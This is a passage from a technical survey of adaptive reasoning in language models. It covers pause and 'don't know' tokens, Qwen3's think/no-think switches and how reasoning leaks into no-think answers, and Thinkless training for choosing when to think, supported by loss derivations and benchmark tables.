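London and Kanade's own experiment shows how large this gap can be. They trained two-layer transformers on parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Without pauses, accuracy fell to chance by the time the strings were 100 bits long. With one pause per bit, the model did much better, but this required extra training labels at each pause for whether the string had at least one 1, at least two, and so on. When they trained only on the final answer, no version beat chance at any length.

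*Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar finding by Pfau and colleagues, who replaced written reasoning with rows of dots. The dots helped on tasks that split into parallel parts, but only with specific, dense supervision, which ordinary text does not provide.

### Letting the model request another step

With fixed pauses, a model has to wait until the last pause to output a word, even if it could already predict the right one. *Catch Your Breath* (Galashov, Jones and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Donald lost his", where "mind" is easy to predict without delay. The paper's method trains the model to signal whether it needs another step.

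It uses a "don't know" token, which the model can output but never reads, and pause tokens, which the model reads but never has to output. This splits the two parts of a control token between separate vocabulary items. The "don't know" token's row in the output matrix provides the score, and the pause token's input embedding provides the next step of computation.

Let M now be the largest number of steps the model can take for each word, so M = 2 means one pause. At step i, the model gives the don't-know token a probability d_i. If it answers instead, it gives the correct word a probability t_i. It has to answer at the last step, so d_M = 0. The probability of answering at step i is then

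s_i = (1 − d_i) · d_1 · d_2 … d_(i−1)

and the loss is

loss = − ln Σ_i s_i · t_i

The sum is the expected accuracy, which averages the model's accuracy at each step according to how likely it is to answer there. With M = 2, writing d for d_1, the loss becomes

loss = − ln [(1 − d) · t_1 + d · t_2]

Suppose the model gives the don't-know token a probability of d = 0.6. Its accuracy is t_1 = 0.3 if it answers at once and t_2 = 0.7 after a pause. The expected accuracy is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.54, so the loss is −ln 0.54, or about 0.616. To see which way training pushes d, take the derivative:

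∂loss/∂d = − (t_2 − t_1) / [(1 − d) · t_1 + d · t_2]

In this example the derivative is −0.4 / 0.54, or about −0.74. A higher d would lower the loss, so training makes the model more likely to pause in similar contexts. If the second step were worse than the first, say t_2 = 0.2, the expected accuracy would be 0.24 and the derivative would be about +0.42. Training would then make a pause less likely. If both steps are equally good, the derivative is zero and this loss doesn't change how likely the model is to pause.

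If no amount of computation would help the model guess a word, t_1 and t_2 are both low and about equal, so the don't-know token gains nothing. This is the main difference from the IDK token of Cohen and colleagues, whose loss rewards the token wherever the model's top guess is wrong.

The derivative depends on relative improvement. For a given d, it is equal whether accuracy triples from 0.01 to 0.03 or from 0.3 to 0.9. The model therefore learns to pause for rare words too, even when it will almost certainly still be wrong after the pause.

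Unlike the IDK token, the new loss needs no safeguards against a model that always outputs "don't know," because such a model answers at the last step, as it would with fixed pauses.

Galashov and colleagues had to make the new don't-know token likely enough for training to work, so they adjusted the logits as if its prior probability were 0.9. With a vocabulary of 100,000, this adds about 11.4 to the token's logit and subtracts about 2.3 from all the others. Cohen and colleagues had suggested a small initial bias of this kind after their smallest models broke down.

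### Adaptive pauses against fixed ones

The experiments used two of Google's open models, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters and the first Gemma with 2 billion. The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on held-out web text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

| Training | Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned | Gemma 2B, fine-tuned | Gemma 2B, trained from scratch |
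|---|---|---|---|
| No pauses | 10.67 | 12.17 | 12.89 |
| No pauses, sequences four times as long | 10.69 | 11.95 | not reported |
| One fixed pause | 10.51 | 12.10 | not reported |
| Three fixed pauses | 10.36 | 11.98 | 12.50 |
| One adaptive pause | 10.35 | 11.87 | not reported |
| Three adaptive pauses | 10.13 | 11.66 | 12.05 |

One adaptive pause beat three fixed ones in both fine-tuned models. The difference in the 4B model was only 0.008, so it is safer to call that a tie, but even a tie is a good result with half as many positions per word. The row with longer sequences is a useful check because it uses the same computation as three pauses to process more real text. In the 2B model, the additional text helped slightly more than three fixed pauses but less than one adaptive pause.

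Much of the benefit comes from the extra steps themselves. Measured by loss, fixed pauses account for a little over half of the total improvement in the 4B model and about a third in the fine-tuned 2B model. The model's control over the steps also matters. Perplexity got much worse when Galashov and colleagues forced the model to answer early at random.

Averaging may also explain part of the gain. The loss uses a weighted average of the predictions at up to four steps, and an average of several predictions is often better than a single one. If the perplexities are computed from the same average, they partly reflect this benefit. The tests on standard benchmarks avoid this issue because the model uses the prediction from only one step for each word.

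On those benchmarks, the adaptive method was still ahead, but by less. The 4B model's accuracy on GSM8K was 47.6% without pauses, 53.2% with three fixed pauses and 53.9% with adaptive ones. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the scores were 49.2%, 52.7% and 54.0%. The largest gain from adaptive pauses over fixed ones was on HellaSwag, from 24.7% to 27.9%, but both scores are close to the 25% that random guessing would get on its four-option questions.

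Fixed pauses worked here without any pauses in pretraining, an approach that Goyal and colleagues had found disappointing. Galashov and colleagues point to several changes, including inserting pauses after every word or word piece instead of at random, and giving the first, second and third pause different identities. The amount of training may matter too. Their fine-tuning used 6.4 million sequences of web text, which is closer to further pretraining than to training on a single task.

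### Where the model pauses

The model rarely pauses after tokens with an obvious continuation, such as "didn", "according" and "able". It pauses longest after plural nouns, such as "devices", "students" and "patients". After single letters and words like "New" and "to", the number of pauses depends on the context. In one sample text, the model paused for a long time after "traditional" but not within a string of digits.

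The pattern is sensible, but it doesn't establish what the don't-know token measures. Many different words could follow "students", so a model that paused whenever it was uncertain would produce much the same list. The loss should teach the model to predict whether another step will help, which is more specific than uncertainty.

Galashov and colleagues tested this by comparing the token's probability at each step with the improvement in accuracy at the next one. The rank correlations were 0.38, 0.16 and 0.27 for the first, second and third steps (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation), so the token classifies only weakly.

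The score is closer to a yes-or-no judgement of whether waiting helps than to an estimate of how much it helps, so it can't be expected to correlate perfectly with the benefit. If waiting always helps in some context, even slightly, the loss is lowest when d is 1. A perfectly trained model would therefore give the same score whether a pause adds one point of accuracy or fifty.

A developer can make the model more selective about pausing by discounting later answers. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a pause is worthwhile only if it raises accuracy by more than about 1% in relative terms. The discount made the model answer noticeably earlier and slightly raised its perplexity. It barely changed the correlations, so the model did not become much better at judging when to wait.

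In the benchmarks, pausing still depended partly on plain uncertainty about the next word. At each step, the software picked the most probable item in the vocabulary, including the don't-know token. Suppose that token has a probability of 0.3 and the best word has 0.25, with the rest spread over hundreds of other words. The model pauses, even though the probability of a pause is below 0.5. If a single word had most of the remaining 0.7, the model would answer. The same probability for the don't-know token can therefore lead to a pause in an open-ended context and an answer in a predictable one.

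### Why adaptive pauses don't save computation

In these experiments, the software inserted all the pauses after every token, in training and at inference, whether or not the model requested them. The don't-know probabilities only determined which of the four predictions the software used. If the model was ready at the first step, the software used that prediction and ignored the other three, which the model had still computed.

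Adding three pauses per token turns a text of 2,048 tokens into a sequence of 8,192. Galashov and colleagues consider the overhead trivial because the hardware can process a token and its pauses in parallel, and they say the real drawback is that pauses clutter the context window. That is reasonable if the concern is waiting time, but the amount of arithmetic still roughly quadruples, which is why their equal-computation baseline needed sequences four times as long.

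This also limits steering. The don't-know token never enters the text, and the pauses are inserted whether or not the model predicts it, so the network can't use the decision as input later. The token affects the text only by determining which prediction the software uses. Suppressing it would make the software always use the first prediction, and forcing it would make the software always use the last. A threshold in between could presumably shift the balance between early and later predictions without retraining, but the published results come from varying the discount during training instead.

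Galashov and colleagues also describe a version, left to future work, that would insert pauses only when the model requests them. This would save computation on easy words. On hard words, the pauses would no longer run in parallel, because the model would have to finish each step before the software could determine whether to add another. The model would also need training on texts with varying numbers of pauses, since the current one has been trained only on texts with all of them.

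### Choosing positions by confidence

A simpler way to put pauses where they might help is to look for the words that the model finds hard. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *Learning to Insert [PAUSE] Tokens for Better Reasoning*, do this in two passes:

1. Run the model over a training answer and record the probability it gives each correct token.
2. Insert a pause before each of the least probable tokens, up to a set number, and train on the result.

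If the answer contains "48 + 24 = 72" and the model gives "72" a probability of only 0.05, the method inserts a pause before "72". It needs no pauses in pretraining and no new loss function. In models of 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, it improved accuracy by up to 4.7 points on GSM8K, 3.2 points on a set of algebra problems and 3.4 points on short programming tasks.

Here, the model's own confidence determines where the pauses go. But Kim and colleagues still mask the loss on predicting a pause, so the model never learns to write one when it is unsure, and the pause doesn't act as a classification. The software can't choose positions the same way at inference either, because the first pass needs the correct answer. The benefit may therefore come largely from the training itself, which Kim and colleagues say puts more weight on difficult tokens.

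Low confidence is also a cruder criterion than the one in *Catch Your Breath*. Suppose two words each have a probability of 0.1, and an extra step would raise the first to 0.5 and leave the second unchanged. The confidence rule puts a pause before both, while the don't-know loss favours a pause only before the first. But nobody has shown that the more complicated method is therefore better overall. Galashov and colleagues did not compare the two directly, because the methods differ in too many ways to match their computation and memory fairly.

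In *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found evidence that pauses can help by changing what the model learns. They trained a small transformer on one kind of number sequence and then on another. When they added a masked pause after every item in the second stage, the model learned the new sequences just as well but forgot far less of the old ones. Its final loss on the old sequences was about 1.5, compared with 6 without pauses.

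They then fine-tuned six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with masked pauses between the steps of written solutions. The models' average scores on five mathematics tests were 1.7 to 6.3 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. More than half of the largest gain comes from seven extra correct answers on a test of 40 problems, so that gain is less reliable than it looks. Still, all six models improved without any pauses in pretraining, so the poor results of Goyal and colleagues and of Ramji and colleagues don't rule out adding pauses only during fine-tuning.

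The 2026 paper also tested a version trained without the mask, which had to predict the pauses. A probe on the token just before each pause could read the current step's result 27.0% of the time, compared with 28.2% with the mask and 13.3% without pauses. Most of this effect therefore comes from where the pauses are, and training the model to predict them reduces it only slightly. The probability of a predicted pause would also be meaningful, but only as a sign that a step has ended, which the full stop before it already shows.

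## Think and no-think switches set by the user

A reasoning block is text at the start of a reply in which the model works through the problem before answering. Like pause tokens, it gives the model more positions to compute with, but it also gives the model written steps to build on. Opening and closing tags mark the block, and chat software usually hides the text between them or shows it separately.

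Reasoning helps most with hard problems. On easy ones it mostly adds delay and cost, so many developers give users a switch that turns it off. Because the user decides whether the model should reason, the switch steers the model but doesn't classify the problem.

### How Qwen3 combines two modes

Alibaba's Qwen3, a family of open models from April 2025, has a well-documented switch between think and no-think modes. Cho (2025) traces the idea to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and believes that Qwen3 was the first open model to offer it.

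According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers first trained the larger models only to reason, then fine-tuned them on a mixture of thinking and no-think examples, a stage they call thinking mode fusion. In thinking examples, the user's message contains the flag /think and the reply begins with a reasoning block that the model itself wrote for a problem from the earlier training. In no-think examples, the flag is /no_think and the reply begins with the opening and closing reasoning tags with nothing between them. The no-think examples cover a wide range of tasks, including coding, translation and role-play.

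Some of the thinking examples in Qwen3's training data have no flag, so the models think by default. In longer conversations, the developers inserted flags at random and had each reply follow the most recent one. The smaller Qwen3 models learned both modes by imitating the larger ones.

Developers can also use the empty block to bypass the flag. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes a chat template setting that writes the empty block at the start of the model's turn, so the model goes straight to its answer. This technique is called forcing when it is used with refusal tokens.

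This training doesn't teach the model which questions need reasoning, so models that choose the mode themselves need different training. A standard loss mask excludes the flag from the loss. The model may well learn to predict the empty block, but only from the flag. The examples without a flag are thinking examples, so the probability of an empty block should be near 1 after /no_think and near 0 otherwise, whether the question is easy or hard.

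The developers tested the switch on conversations with flags scattered through them. Qwen3-32B scored 88.7 after fusion and 98.9 after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded following the flags, among many other things. But think mode became slightly less accurate on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, falling from 83.8% before fusion to 81.4% after the final stage. The developers suspect that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skills.

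### Closing the block early

A user can also limit the reasoning without turning it off. When the reasoning reaches a chosen length, the software stops it and adds a sentence saying that time is short, then the closing tag. The model then answers from its unfinished reasoning. Qwen's developers did not train the model to do this. They think the ability comes from learning both modes, since a partial block of reasoning lies between a full one and an empty one.

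Some small models need such a limit. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B sometimes reasoned indefinitely without writing the closing tag, so it forced the thinking block to end after 32,000 tokens. The suspected cause is that the smallest models had too little reinforcement learning on their own outputs.

Limiting the whole reply is much riskier than closing the thinking block, because the model may run out of tokens before it answers. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), Qwen3-8B was limited to 256 tokens per problem on the school mathematics test GSM8K. It solved 87.5% of the problems in no-think mode but 18.0% in think mode, where 98.6% of its replies hit the limit. The two modes performed equally well only at a limit of 2,048 tokens.

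### Tags, flags and ordinary words

Papers use "control token" and "thinking token" for three different things. The opening and closing tags are single items in Qwen3's vocabulary, so they are control tokens in the strict sense. The flags are ordinary text that the tokenizer splits into pieces. Users are meant to type the flags, so the software can't filter them out as it would a refusal token. A flag in a pasted document could presumably switch the mode too.

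*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses "thinking tokens" to mean ordinary words such as "wait", "hmm" and "however", which often mark a point where a model checks or abandons a step. In 6,023 answers from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, wrong answers contained twice as many of these words as right answers did. Hard problems might cause both the errors and the extra thinking tokens, so this alone doesn't show that the words do harm. But when the researchers lowered the logits of eight such words and phrases, the model used about 1,000 fewer tokens per answer on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with little change in accuracy.

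Words like "wait" can steer a model even though nobody designed them to. Ding and colleagues inserted one "wait" into each of 100 answers that had none, and the probability of another "wait" rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 positions.

### How much reasoning remains in no-think mode

Counting words like "wait" is also a rough way to check whether the switch works. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counted them in both modes of Qwen3-8B and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no reasoning mode.

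| Test | Model and mode | Accuracy | Average tokens | Reflection words, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B, think | 63.3% | 11,394 | 12,184 |
| | Qwen3-8B, no-think | 24.0% | 4,062 | 184 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.7% | 1,729 | 0 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B, think | 92.8% | 4,384 | 83,703 |
| | Qwen3-8B, no-think | 82.9% | 958 | 646 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.9% | 703 | 0 |
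| GPQA | Qwen3-8B, think | 59.1% | 7,451 | 66,152 |
| | Qwen3-8B, no-think | 47.9% | 1,365 | 616 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30.2% | 775 | 0 |

The switch has a large effect, but Wang and colleagues stress that some reasoning still appears in no-think mode. In one of their examples, the model leaves the thinking block empty, works through the problem in the visible answer and then interrupts itself with "Wait".

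The leak is small when measured by reflection words. The published percentages imply that the model answered each problem ten times, so on MATH-500 it wrote about one reflection word per eight answers in no-think mode, compared with 17 per answer in think mode. The counts also vary between evaluations. A separate evaluation of Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024 found only 24 reflection words in no-think mode, although it found more in think mode than the first evaluation did. If one "wait" makes the next more likely, as Ding and colleagues found, a few rambling answers could account for much of the total.

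Wang and colleagues also used another language model to judge the answers of three Qwen3 models, and it detected reasoning outside the empty block in 92% to 100% of no-think answers. These rates may overstate how often the switch failed, because the judge counted any chain of reasoning in the visible answer. A normal worked solution to a mathematics problem contains one, and the prompt in the published example includes an instruction to reason step by step. The judge's published results don't include Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which might have had a similar rate.

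The two models are also hard to compare, because they differ in much more than the switch. The paper gives the older model's MATH-500 score as 60% in this comparison and 75% elsewhere.

A controlled experiment by Wang and colleagues gives better evidence of leakage. They trained three versions of one base model, one on reasoning only, one on direct answers only, and one on a mixture of the two. On MATH-500, the version trained on direct answers wrote 430 tokens per answer and no reflection words. The mixed version in no-think mode wrote 2,971 tokens and about 13 reflection words per answer. It was also far more accurate, at 77.4% compared with 53.1%, so some users might prefer it, though those who want short answers would consider the steering a failure.

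### What separates the modes

Wang and colleagues then varied the training data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found four factors that shorten no-think answers. The table gives an example of each on MATH-500.

| Change in training | No-think tokens | No-think accuracy | Think accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140,000 examples instead of 20,000 | 2,214 → 776 | 60.1% → 63.9% | 83.2% → 86.6% |
| Different questions for the two modes (40,000 examples) | 1,438 → 943 | 62.1% → 61.8% | 85.5% → 84.4% |
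| Two no-think examples per think example instead of about one (80,000 examples) | 1,086 → 761 | 63.2% → 66.8% | 85.9% → 84.7% |
| A phase of reasoning only before the mixture (20,000 examples) | 2,214 → 870 | 60.1% → 47.3% | 83.2% → 83.4% |

More data is the most convincing of the four, since it shortened no-think answers and raised accuracy in both modes. But all the examples were mathematics problems, and the control didn't carry over well to science. On GPQA, the model trained on 140,000 examples wrote 4,583 tokens in no-think mode, up from 977 before the training.

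The benefit of using different questions is surprising, because refusal tokens steered better when training included contrast examples, which pair similar prompts with different responses. Giving the model both a long and a short answer to the same question should similarly have made the flag more influential. Variety may explain the result, since 40,000 paired examples cover only half as many questions as 40,000 unpaired ones. Unpaired questions also don't always help. At 80,000 examples, they cut no-think accuracy from 63.2% to 56.1%.

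More no-think data can weaken the think mode. With the total fixed at 80,000 examples, think accuracy on AIME 2024 was 31.3% when the ratio of think to no-think examples was 2:1 and 20.6% when it was 1:4. The drop could be due to having fewer think examples, but Cao, Zhang and Bloem (2026), in *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models*, found a similar effect with the number of think examples fixed at 1,500. Qwen3-4B's think accuracy fell from 22.4% to 19.9% as they raised the number of no-think examples from 375 to 6,000. Across all their training settings, think and no-think accuracy had a correlation of −0.58.

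Training on reasoning first follows the order used for Qwen3. Wang and colleagues suggest that it helps because the model no longer has to learn how to reason and when to reason at the same time, though they haven't tested this. With 20,000 examples, training in this order shortened the answers but lowered accuracy by 13 points. With 140,000, it cut the length from 776 to 586 tokens and lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points.

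The final recipe combines 140,000 paired examples with the two phases. Compared with an ordinary mixture of 80,000 examples, it cut no-think answers on MATH-500 from 1,086 to 586 tokens and reflection words from 5,917 to 522. Accuracy in both modes stayed about the same. Roughly 60% of the token reduction came from the additional data alone.

The recipe reduces how much reasoning leaks into no-think answers, but those answers are less accurate than the original model's. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 75.4% of MATH-500 with 641 tokens per answer, whereas the recipe's no-think mode solves 63.6% with only slightly fewer tokens. On multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics (MMLU-STEM), no-think accuracy fell from 81.0% with the ordinary mixture to 60.6% with the recipe, below the original model's 66.3%. Leaked reasoning had apparently produced many of the correct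 answers under the ordinary mixture.

*Path-Lock Expert* (2026) changes the network instead of the data. Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward block, which processes every position separately. The method gives each layer two such blocks, one per mode, and the control token determines which one the model uses. No-think answers therefore run through weights reserved for that mode, even if the prompt encourages reasoning. The change made no-think answers shorter and more accurate, with fewer reflection words, and preserved performance in think mode.

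### The role of "Okay"

The tags may matter less than the text next to them. In *Mid-Think*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured which opening tokens Qwen3-8B attends to while it writes. The model attended mainly to "Okay", the first word of nearly all its reasoning, in think mode and to the blank line after the closing tag in no-think mode. High attention doesn't prove that a token causes anything, so they also started replies in different ways and let the model continue. The AIME problems here are from 2022 to 2024.

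| Start of the reply | MATH-500 accuracy | AIME accuracy | Reflection words on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty block | 83.2% | 21.3% | 2,082 |
| Opening tag, then "Okay" | 94.6% | 71.6% | 81,367 |
| "Okay" with no tag | 94.1% | 72.7% | 80,272 |
| A tag the model wasn't trained on, then "Okay" | 94.0% | 72.7% | 81,075 |
| Empty block, then "Okay" | 92.3% | 55.3% | 33,724 |

"Okay" without the opening tag produced as much reasoning as normal think mode. This makes sense if nearly every reasoning text in the training data begins with "Okay" and hardly any direct answer does, because the word then carries the same information as the tag and the model can rely on either. The tag may still have an effect of its own, which could be tested by following it with a different first word.

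The opening word that triggers reasoning depends on the model's training data. Starting with "We" instead of "Okay" after an empty think block left Qwen3-8B close to its no-think accuracy. But "We" raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 82.4% to 88.8% for a model whose reasoning usually starts with "We need".

Yang and colleagues use the conflict between the two signals to create an intermediate mode without any training. The software writes an empty block, then a new tag and "Okay". With this start, Qwen3-8B scored 92.3% on MATH-500 with 2,753 tokens per answer, compared with 94.6% and 5,557 tokens in think mode. It kept about 80% of the accuracy gained by thinking while using 38% of the extra tokens. With Qwen3-14B, the method matched the accuracy of a 5,000-token limit with 2,589 tokens instead of 4,136.

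The method works less well on harder tasks. On a programming test, Qwen3-8B scored 40.8% in no-think mode, 49.7% in the intermediate mode and 65.9% in think mode. The method also offers only one intermediate level, whereas a token limit can be set to any value.

Further training can undo the effect of a no-think switch. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B more reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, entirely in no-think mode. Its no-think accuracy on AIME rose from 21.3% to 62.9%, but the average answer grew from 4,520 to 13,591 tokens, and the count of reflection words rose from 447 to 11,936. The model still left the think block empty, but it had learned to reason in the answer that followed.

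Training in the intermediate mode kept the think and no-think modes further apart than training in think mode did. It took 46 hours instead of 54, and the resulting model scored 72.4% on AIME in think mode, compared with 69.8% after think-mode training. Most of that difference comes from a drop caused by think-mode training, since the model had scored 71.6% before either kind of training.

### What released models offer

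Alibaba abandoned the combined design within three months. In July 2025 it released new versions of Qwen3 as separate models, some that always think and some that never do. Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, called this a reversal of the April design. Alibaba said it made the change because training the models separately would give the best quality, according to ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning*. In its documentation, Qwen also cites user requests and further research.

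Lin, one of Qwen3's developers, later explained why the two modes are hard to combine, in a post summarised by gmagazine. Training rewards a direct-answer model for being brief and a reasoning model for using more tokens on hard problems. Merging them carelessly makes the reasoning too long and the direct answers less concise. Lin attributes this mainly to the data. That view fits the results of Wang and colleagues better than it fits the case for separate weights in *Path-Lock Expert*.

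The switch has since returned, in several forms:

| Model | What the user can control |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, April 2025 | Thinking on or off, through the template or a flag in the message; a token limit |
| Qwen3, July 2025 | The choice between two separate models |
| Qwen3.5 | Thinking on or off, with an empty block for off |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Thinking on or off; an effort level |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | An effort level only |
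| Gemma 4 | Thinking on or off, through a flag in the prompt |

*S1Arena-MM* (2026) is the source for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, and it also lists MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni as having an official thinking mode. Interfaze's copy of the documentation for the largest Qwen3.8 model, *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*, states that users can't disable thinking. Wang and colleagues write that users can also control reasoning in Google's Gemini (with an adjustable token limit), OpenAI's gpt-oss (with several depths of reasoning) and DeepSeek V3.1.

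Flags typed into a message have mostly disappeared. According to the documentation for Qianwen, Alibaba's model platform, /think and /no_think work only on the open Qwen3 models that combine thinking and non-thinking modes and on two hosted models from April 2025. The token limit works on every thinking model since Qwen3.

An effort level appears to be a weaker control than a forced empty block, which at least guarantees that the block contains no reasoning. In the comments on *Update chat_template.jinja*, a proposed fix to the Qwen3.8-27B chat template, users suggest that the setting just adds a sentence about effort to the system prompt, and complain that the model writes test code even for simple tasks. Like the politeness tags in machine translation, such a sentence influences the model without guaranteeing the result.

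The sentence or flag can also affect the answer when the model does no reasoning. *S1Arena-MM* gave models the prompt for thinking mode but forced the reasoning block to be empty. Qwen3.8-27B and the Gemma models it tested were 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate on questions about images and video than when thinking was turned off in the official way. The most likely reason is that the models rarely saw a thinking-mode prompt followed by an empty block in training. Qwen3.5 doesn't have this problem because its prompts for the two modes are identical.

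The setting still makes a large difference in recent models. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested Qwen-3.8-Flash on a game in which teams must share information to defuse a bomb. The teams succeeded in 20.4% of games with thinking off, 30.6% with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no limit. With the limit, fewer teams ran out of time than with thinking off, but wrong actions rose from 97 to 109, so a little reasoning made the teams act more often without making them more accurate.

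## Think tokens the model chooses for itself

With a switch like Qwen3's, users often can't tell which questions need reasoning, because that depends on what the model can do without it. Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, trained a model to make the choice. It begins every reply with either a think token, which leads to long reasoning, or a short token, which leads to a concise solution. Since the model generates this token itself, the token's probability can depend on the question, so the token can both classify the question and steer the reply.

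### Warm-up on paired answers

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a long and a short answer to each training question. The long answers came from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and the short ones from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small model tuned for concise mathematics. They put the think token before each long answer and the short token before each short one.

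To test how well the tokens steered the model at this stage, the researchers inserted each one by hand. The table shows the results with their largest dataset.

| Test | Accuracy, think token | Tokens | Accuracy, short token | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.7% | 18,685 | 8.0% | 3,977 |
| MATH-500 | 83.6% | 6,209 | 72.8% | 989 |
| Minerva Algebra | 95.3% | 3,064 | 90.5% | 690 |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 2,363 | 82.0% | 441 |

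The steering works, and a model that chose well when to think would be valuable. Thinking nearly quadruples accuracy on AIME but barely improves it on GSM8K, where it uses five times as many tokens.

After the warm-up, though, the model has no basis for choosing between the tokens. Every question appears once with each token in the warm-up data, so the best prediction is a probability of 0.5 for each, however hard the question is. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) got roughly this result in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*, after giving other models a similar warm-up. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model skipped reasoning on 42% of MATH-500 and 54% of the much harder AIME 2024.

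### When thinking pays

The model learns to choose through reinforcement learning. It writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. In Thinkless, a correct short answer scores 1, a correct long answer scores 1 − g, and a wrong answer scores −1 in either mode.

Let p_s be the chance of a correct answer after the short token and p_t the chance after the think token. The expected rewards are

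short: p_s − (1 − p_s) = 2p_s − 1

think: (1 − g) · p_t − (1 − p_t) = (2 − g) · p_t − 1

Thinking therefore has the higher expected reward when

p_t / p_s > 2 / (2 − g)

The released training script sets the reward for a correct long answer to 0.5, so g = 0.5 and thinking has to make a correct answer at least 1.33 times as likely.

This rule is hard to meet on questions of medium difficulty. If the model gets a question right 70% of the time with a short answer and 90% of the time with a long one, the ratio is only 1.29, so the reward favours the short answer even though it is 20 points less accurate. Once short-answer accuracy is above 75%, the reward can never favour thinking. On a very hard question, an improvement from 1% to 2% is enough to favour thinking, but the expected reward differs by only 0.01, which gives training a weak signal. If both modes always fail, the question provides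 no information about which to use.

In the warm-up results, the ratio is 3.8 on AIME and 1.15 on MATH-500, so a model that had to use one mode for a whole test would think only on AIME. Any reason to think on MATH-500 must come from differences between its problems.

### Why ordinary training collapses

The standard algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Fang and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question and computed each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. Training raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others.

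GRPO averages the training signal over all the tokens in an answer, so a control token followed by T tokens gets a weight of 1 / (T + 1). That is about 0.002 when T is 500 and 0.0002 when T is 5,000. When Fang and colleagues used plain GRPO, fewer than 10 of the 1,024 answers per update were long within 120 updates. The model had collapsed into one mode and chose short answers for easy and hard questions alike.

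They attribute the collapse to the weights, since a short answer moves its control token much further than a long answer does. The mechanism is slightly subtler for a single question. Let p be the probability of the think token, w_t and w_s the weights on the control token in long and short answers, and S the sum of the long answers' advantages. Advantages in a group add up to zero, so the short answers' advantages sum to −S. If all answers in a mode have the same length, the push on the difference between the two tokens' logits is

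S · [(1 − p) · w_t + p · w_s]

(This leaves out the algorithm's limits on the size of each update.) The sign depends only on S, so the unequal weights affect the model's speed but not its direction. With the weights above, the bracket is about 0.002 when p = 0.99 and 0.0002 when p = 0.01, so the model can move away from thinking roughly nine times as fast as it can return to it. Once long answers are rare, most groups contain none, so S is zero and those groups don't move the model back toward thinking. Hard questions also tend to get longer answers in both modes, so the questions that favour thinking get less weight than the easy ones.

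### The decoupled objective

Fang and colleagues fixed this by separating the control token from the rest of the answer. For each answer, training maximises

α · L_0 + (1 / T) · Σ_(t=1…T) L_t − β · KL

Here L_0 is the usual GRPO term for the control token, and L_t is the term for the t-th token after it. The KL divergence, weighted by β, penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. α is fixed at 1/1000 whatever the length of the answer, so the bracket in the formula above equals α for every p, and the model can return to thinking as fast as it left it.

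A weight of 1/1000 is half what GRPO would give the control token in a 500-token answer and five times what it would give in a 5,000-token answer. The fix therefore depends more on giving both modes the same weight than on making that weight large.

With the new objective, the share of long answers first rose because they were more often correct, then fell as the short answers improved. The accuracy of long answers also dropped late in training. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the model using long answers for questions that were, on average, harder than before.

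Fang and colleagues compared α = 0.001 with α = 0.5. With the higher value, questions whose short answers were all correct appeared earlier in training, because the model learned to sort questions faster. They consider this fast sorting a risk. If a question's short answers are poor at first, the model will send it to the long mode and never practise the short answers that might have become good enough. This is plausible, but the comparison measured the number of correct short answers, not the accuracy of the finished models.

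### Results against the base model and a router

A router is a separate model that sends each question to either a reasoning model or an ordinary one. Fang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the router. Each cell gives accuracy, average tokens, and the share of questions on which the system used thinking.

| Test | Base model | Router | Thinkless |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.0%; 18,063 | 16.7%; 9,296; 47% thinking | 27.3%; 7,099; 100% thinking |
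| MATH-500 | 86.1%; 5,675 | 79.5%; 2,748; 25% thinking | 81.8%; 2,555; 52% thinking |
| Minerva Algebra | 95.8%; 3,029 | 92.5%; 795; 6% thinking | 94.6%; 1,144; 26% thinking |
| GSM8K | 83.5%; 1,919 | 85.9%; 563; 2% thinking | 84.2%; 624; 13% thinking |

Thinkless uses 55% to 67% fewer tokens than the base model. Its accuracy is about four points lower on MATH-500 and drops much less elsewhere. More than half of the MATH-500 loss was already there after the warm-up, when the model scored 83.6% with thinking forced on.

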